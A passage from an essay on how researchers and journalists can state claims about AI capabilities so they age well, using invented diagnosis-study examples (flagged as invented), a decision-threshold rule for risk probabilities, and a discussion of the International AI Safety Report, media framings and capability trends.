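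Authors would label their main claim and describe the model and settings. When a journal accepts the paper, they would add a note listing newer models that might change the result. If the claim is important and likely to age, they would also choose a few revealing cases in advance, such as borderline or safety-critical ones, and try them on a newer model. Iacono calls this a "sentinel bridge". The original results would stay as they were, and the update would have its own date. Authors would name a date or event that should prompt the next review.

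The label and the note take a few sentences. The extra tests take time and money, but less than repeating the whole study after every release, which Iacono considers often unnecessary. Nobody has yet shown that a small set of cases predicts the result of a full repeat, or that different reviewers would give a claim the same label. Iacono also does not estimate how quickly any kind of claim becomes outdated, so the categories can't be used to set expiry dates.

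Iacono labelled his own paper and set a review for July 2027 at the latest. He could not report exactly which version of GPT-5.6 Sol Pro had helped him write it, because ChatGPT did not show him. Neither proposal lets authors report what a company hides. Some products also pass requests between models. For example, Anthropic disclosed that requests to Claude Fable 5 that set off its safeguards could go to Claude Opus 4.8 instead.

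A fully described test can also be a bad test. Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that their audit could check whether authors had described their prompts but not whether the prompts were good. Neither proposal can stop a journalist from leaving out the details, but authors can make this less likely by putting the most important details in the sentence people will probably quote.

### Two claims rewritten

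Gringras and Salahshoor imagine a 2026 study in which researchers test GPT-4o mini on medical cases. They give it no examples, tools or web search, and it has no reasoning mode. The abstract concludes that language models "fail at clinical diagnosis", and a newspaper turns this into "AI fails at clinical diagnosis". With invented figures, a better version might be:

> Between 2 and 13 March 2026, we tested GPT-4o mini on 100 written cases picked at random from a teaching collection. GPT-4o mini is a small 2024 model, well behind the best now available. Without worked examples, tools, web search or a reasoning mode, it named the correct diagnosis first in 52 cases. Twenty family doctors who read the same cases averaged 68. We expect this score to hold for this version of the model but not for its successors, which need a new test.

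The random choice of cases addresses Bowman's third question, since nobody picked them to trick the model. Readers need the doctors' score for comparison because 52 could be good or bad, depending on how hard the cases were. A newspaper could shorten this to "2024 AI model does worse than family doctors on written cases" and keep the model's age, the comparison and the task.

Now suppose that a company announces that "AI is better than doctors at diagnosis" after testing a stronger model on the same cases. Again with invented figures, a more accurate claim would be:

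> In May 2026, we tested GPT-5.5 on 100 written cases, with its reasoning mode at the highest setting and access to web search. Over five runs, it named the correct diagnosis first in an average of 84 cases. Twenty family doctors, who could not look anything up, averaged 68. Neither the model nor the doctors could question or examine a patient, and we did not test how well doctors do with the model's help. We expect later models to do at least as well on these cases, but a hospital should test the version and settings it plans to use.

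The result is still impressive, but readers can now see that the model had an advantage and that the test left out much of a doctor's work. Real evidence has had similar limits. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI had diagnosed more accurately than physicians in some simulations but was not reliable or consistent enough for real clinics. They also cited research in which a model's accuracy alone did not reliably predict how well people performed when working with it.

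The two original headlines contradict each other. Both rewritten claims could be true.

### Keeping the probability separate from the decision

Some claims about AI are probabilities, such as the chance that a model will soon be able to break into a bank. A researcher may be tempted to raise or lower such a number "to be safe". But the cost of a mistake should affect what people do about a risk, not how likely they say it is. A simple rule for the decision is:

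prepare if probability × avoidable loss > cost of preparing

The lowest probability that justifies preparing is therefore the cost divided by the avoidable loss. Suppose a bank can spend $1 million on security that would save it $20 million in an attack. It should spend the money if it thinks an attack is more than 5% likely (1 ÷ 20 = 0.05), even though it may believe an attack probably won't happen. If the security would save only $10 million, the threshold rises to 10%.

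Suppose a researcher thinks the chance is 10%, and both the bank and a small firm read the forecast. The firm would also have to spend $1 million but could save only $5 million, so its threshold is 20%.

| Published probability | Bank (threshold 5%) | Small firm (threshold 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, the honest estimate | Prepares | Does not prepare |
| 30%, raised "to be safe" | Prepares | Prepares |
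| 3%, lowered to avoid hype | Does not prepare | Does not prepare |

The raised number leads the firm to spend $1 million to avoid an expected loss of $500,000. The lowered number leads the bank to save $1 million and accept an expected loss of $2 million. In each case the other reader still makes the right choice, so the researcher may never notice the harm. Readers who know that the researcher adjusts the numbers can't correct them without knowing the size of the adjustment.

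Erring in either direction also puts someone at risk. A low estimate of a model's hacking ability protects a company that might otherwise rely on the model to test its security, but endangers a company that has to defend itself against the model.

The rule works less well for extreme risks. If the avoidable loss is a million times the cost of preparing, the threshold is a probability of one in a million, and nobody can reliably tell that from one in a hundred million. Bowman's premise that even a small risk of global catastrophe warrants a dramatic response therefore needs some evidence that the risk is not vanishingly small and that the response would reduce it.

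A researcher who is unsure can give a range. If the range is 3% to 15%, the bank's threshold falls inside it, so further testing may be worth paying for.

Bengio and colleagues call a similar problem for governments the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts too early may entrench rules that don't work, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. The danger of entrenching a bad rule counts as a drawback of preparing, not as a reason to state a lower probability.

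### How the International AI Safety Report expresses uncertainty

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by Bengio and colleagues for policymakers, lists five things that "most experts agree" AI can currently do and five that it cannot. The second list includes multi-day projects without human help, housework by robots, and mathematical or scientific problems that require new insight.

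The claim about new insight was soon out of date. The report came out in February 2026, using evidence from before December 2025, and within months AI had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics. The word "currently" made the claim defensible when it appeared, but readers couldn't tell from it which of the five limits might disappear first. A label like Iacono's could have marked the claim about mathematics as likely to age quickly.

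Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and call reviews like theirs "static snapshots". They warn that results depend so much on the prompt and the test examples that it is hard to prove a model cannot do something dangerous. Because a yearly report was too slow, they introduced shorter Key Updates. The second appeared six weeks after the first, according to PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025).

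They handle disagreement about the future with four scenarios for 2030, developed with the OECD, in which progress stalls, slows, continues at its recent pace or accelerates. Each has a historical parallel. For example, passenger aircraft got much faster between 1930 and 1960 and then stopped getting faster, while DNA sequencing improved at an increasing rate.

Bengio and colleagues call all four scenarios plausible and report "little expert consensus" on which is most likely. This is honest but hard to use in a decision, because one reader may take "plausible" to mean 5% and another 40%. The bank in the example needs to know which is meant.

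Claims about future AI progress are more helpful when they give numbers from each side. In one pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. An average of 14% would have hidden the disagreement. When forecasters assumed that AI could outperform human researchers on month-long projects, their estimates rose to 18%, which suggests that some of their doubt was about whether AI would reach that level.

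### Four types of media depiction

Newspapers and social media usually state claims about AI more strongly than expert reports do. Morris (2026), in *VET*, sorts American depictions of AI by whether they portray it as good or bad, and by their assumptions about how well it works and how quickly it will improve, spread and change society. She identifies four common types and criticizes all of them.

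| Type | Attitude to AI | Assumed ability | Assumed pace | Example | Main fault, according to Morris |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hype | Very positive | High | Fast | Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* | Encourages too much trust and ignores obstacles to adoption |
| Doom | Very negative | High | Fast | Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Makes people overestimate unlikely disasters |
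| Denial | Very negative | Low | Slow | Bender and Hanna's book *The AI Con* | Ignores evidence that AI is useful |
| Normalcy | Neutral to positive | Moderate | Slow | Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* | Leaves people unprepared for rapid change |

The three questions can help writers check their own claims, because evidence about one may not settle another. An article may show that AI can write good code, for instance, without showing that this will be good for programmers or that companies will adopt it quickly. Morris also recommends comparing AI with the people who do a job now instead of with perfection. A diagnostic system that makes mistakes could still help patients if it makes fewer than doctors do.

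Her labels are less useful, because categorising a text does not show whether it is right. She thinks people in the Denial group contradict themselves when they say both that AI is ineffective and that organisations may adopt it too quickly. But Michigan's fraud-detection program harmed people because the state used it when it did not work.

Morris also implies that the disasters in Doom stories are extremely unlikely, but she doesn't give a probability. She notes that Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance of doom at 10%, 20% or even 50%. She may be right that such figures are too high, but she needs to support her view with a number and reasons as much as he does.

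### Trends and forecasts

A trend can help readers judge how long a test result will stay current. Bengio and colleagues reported that AI could complete software tasks that take a person 30 minutes about 80% of the time, and that this length had been doubling roughly every seven months. If the trend continues, the length at a later date is:

future length = current length × 2^(months elapsed ÷ doubling time in months)

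Three hours is six times as long as 30 minutes, so reaching it takes about 2.6 doublings, or 18 months. The report's evidence ended in December 2025, so on this trend models would have reached three hours in the middle of 2027. They reached it in April 2026. A reader who used the trend would still have been closer than one who assumed that the limit would stay at 30 minutes.

By July 2026, a United Nations scientific panel had put the doubling time for the complexity of AI's tasks at four to seven months, according to The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). The difference between those rates compounds. Over two years, tasks that start at 30 minutes would grow to about five and a half hours at the slower rate and 32 hours at the faster one.

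The trend also applies only to what the researchers measured. Bengio and colleagues note that many professional settings need a success rate above 80%. The test tasks also leave out common difficulties of real work, such as incomplete information and coordinating with others. AI's ability to complete longer test tasks is therefore weak evidence about how many jobs it can take over.

A forecast can go beyond a trend by giving a probability for a particular result. Bengio and colleagues cite experts who saw a 50% chance that AI would score 55% by 2027 on the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, and 75% by 2030. The best reported FrontierMath score had reached 94% by September 2026, although that figure may cover a different set of problems. The experts seem to have been much too cautious. Because they gave numbers, readers can see by how much, which they couldn't do if the experts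 had only called such scores "plausible".

Bowman wanted better forecasts so that researchers could check surprising new claims against them and prepare tests for abilities that models do not yet have. When he wrote, the best methods mostly forecast how well a larger model would predict text, which is hard to translate into what the model could do for a user.

Authors can also make small forecasts. The invented GPT-4o mini study could give an 80% chance that a small model released by March 2027 will score above 68 on the same cases with the same settings. Readers would then know not to rely on the score of 52 for long, and anyone with access to the cases could later check the forecast.
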